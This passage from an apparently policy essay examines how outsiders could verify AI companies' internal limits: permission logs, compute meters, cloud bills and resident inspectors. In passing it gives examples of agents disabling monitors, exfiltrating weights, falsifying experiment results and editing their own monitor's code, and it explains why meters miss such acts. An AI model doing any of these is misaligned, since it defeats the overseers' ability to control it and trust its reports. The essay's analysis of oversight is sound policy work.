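| Distance from a reference policy | Nobody, unless an outsider keeps the reference or its hash | Nothing |

Using a model only inside the company weakens permission logs more than other evidence, because there are fewer outside records to check them against. When an office agent emails someone outside the company, the recipient's mail server keeps its own record of the message. An internal agent that edits the company's code or changes a training run's settings leaves records only on the company's machines.

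Sandbox tests get better independent scrutiny because companies already hire outsiders to run or review some of them. However, an evaluator sees the version of the model that the company supplies, in an environment set up for the test. The company's staff may be using another version with more tools.

A company that charges customers by the token has to count tokens carefully, but it bills nobody for internal use, so it has less incentive to keep good records there. Distance from a reference policy is no easier to check, and helpful-only versions would fail any strict cap on distance from the public model because the company deliberately trained them to behave differently.

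Renting chips makes the largest difference to checking chip-hours, because a cloud provider wants to be paid for every chip and its customer can't alter the provider's copy of the bill. But the provider may have a stake in its customer, as Microsoft does in OpenAI and Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. Google also runs its own AI models in its own data centres, so in that case it is both cloud provider and developer.

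If the company owns the site, the electricity supplier may be the only outsider with a continuous record of its power use. Utilities typically record consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, which is enough to set an upper bound on total compute but far too infrequent to detect the regular power swings of a training run. If the site generates some of its own power, the supplier's records could cover only part of the total.

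### Whether compute is the best thing to check

Physical measures of compute seem to remain most usable when a model never leaves the company, because electricity suppliers and cloud providers keep their own records. But these records are weak evidence of whether the company kept to its limits on what the system may do or on how hard it may optimize. AI laboratories also use enormous amounts of compute internally for legitimate work, such as training new models, testing old ones, generating data and running safety experiments.

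A site that draws a gigawatt could power about a million H100s, at the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations a day, more than three times the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵, so a high total would be normal. An unauthorised project using 1% of the chips could reach the threshold in about 29 days, and an inspector watching the site's total would have to notice a change of 1% at most.

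A meter also can't show what a model can access. An agent that switched off a monitor or copied the model's weights to an outside server might use no more energy than one that fixed a bug. Transformer describes a less obvious danger, in which a model slightly falsifies the results of its developer's experiments. That would take hardly any extra compute.

California's panel proposes that companies disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This would be more useful than a site total because it concerns a particular use. It would also give the state a baseline if it gained the power to cap AI systems' role in designing their successors, which the panel also proposes. But only the company could break the total down by purpose. If OpenAI's hundredfold increase took the share of compute used this way from 0.1% to 10%, and the chips were already fully occupied, neither a power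 meter nor the cloud provider's bill would have shown a change.

An outside record of total compute is still worth having, especially for an inspector who also has access to the company's other records.

### Inspectors inside the company

Kwon and Casper contrast AI companies with US nuclear power plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives. A resident inspector at an AI company could read the current permission settings instead of a copy prepared for the regulator. The inspector could also try to open an outside web page from a test machine, watch staff shut down a model, and keep the hash of an agreed reference policy. These checks need no new hardware, and they concern what a model can access, which the power meter can't measure.

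The inspector could also use compute to check whether the company's records are complete. The company would list every job it ran, and the inspector would compare the total chip-hours with the cloud provider's bills or the meter. The inspector would then read the instructions, permissions and logs of randomly chosen jobs. As with random queries to a model, this sample could show whether the company generally respects its limits but would probably miss a single serious breach. The chip-hour comparison could also miss a small unlisted job, because the total is uncertain.

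Inspectors couldn't read every transcript themselves. Anthropic's search after its sandbox incidents covered about 481 million transcripts, and an inspector who read one a minute for eight hours a day would need about a million working days to finish. Inspectors would have to use AI to select the transcripts worth reading, ideally AI that the company under inspection didn't build.

California has begun to prepare for such inspectors but does not require them. In September 2026 the governor asked experts to consider making leading AI companies host an independent verification organization on site (Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (2026)). Two laws from the same month set standards for AI auditors, though no company has to hire one. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests likely to impair their objectivity (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation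 Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). The November recommendations would go further by requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)).

Who pays the inspector also matters. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work continues. The November panel suggested that state officials assign auditors to companies. That would reduce the pressure, though an inspector who spends years in one company's offices could still come to share its views. Each additional person with access to a model's weights, including an inspector, also makes theft slightly more likely.

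Inspectors would also need someone to act on what they found. Transformer reported in July that California's governor couldn't force a company to do anything in response to an alarming risk summary. The November panel wants the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. For now, much enforcement happens after harm is done. In the week of the panel's report, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for its agents' cyberattacks.

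The comparison with nuclear plants is weakest on the limits themselves. A reactor has written operating limits, which an inspector can check against instrument readings. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages risk, but not to list which systems each internal model may use or how much effort it may spend on a task. An inspector who found an agent editing its own monitor's code would first need a dated record of whether the company had allowed it.
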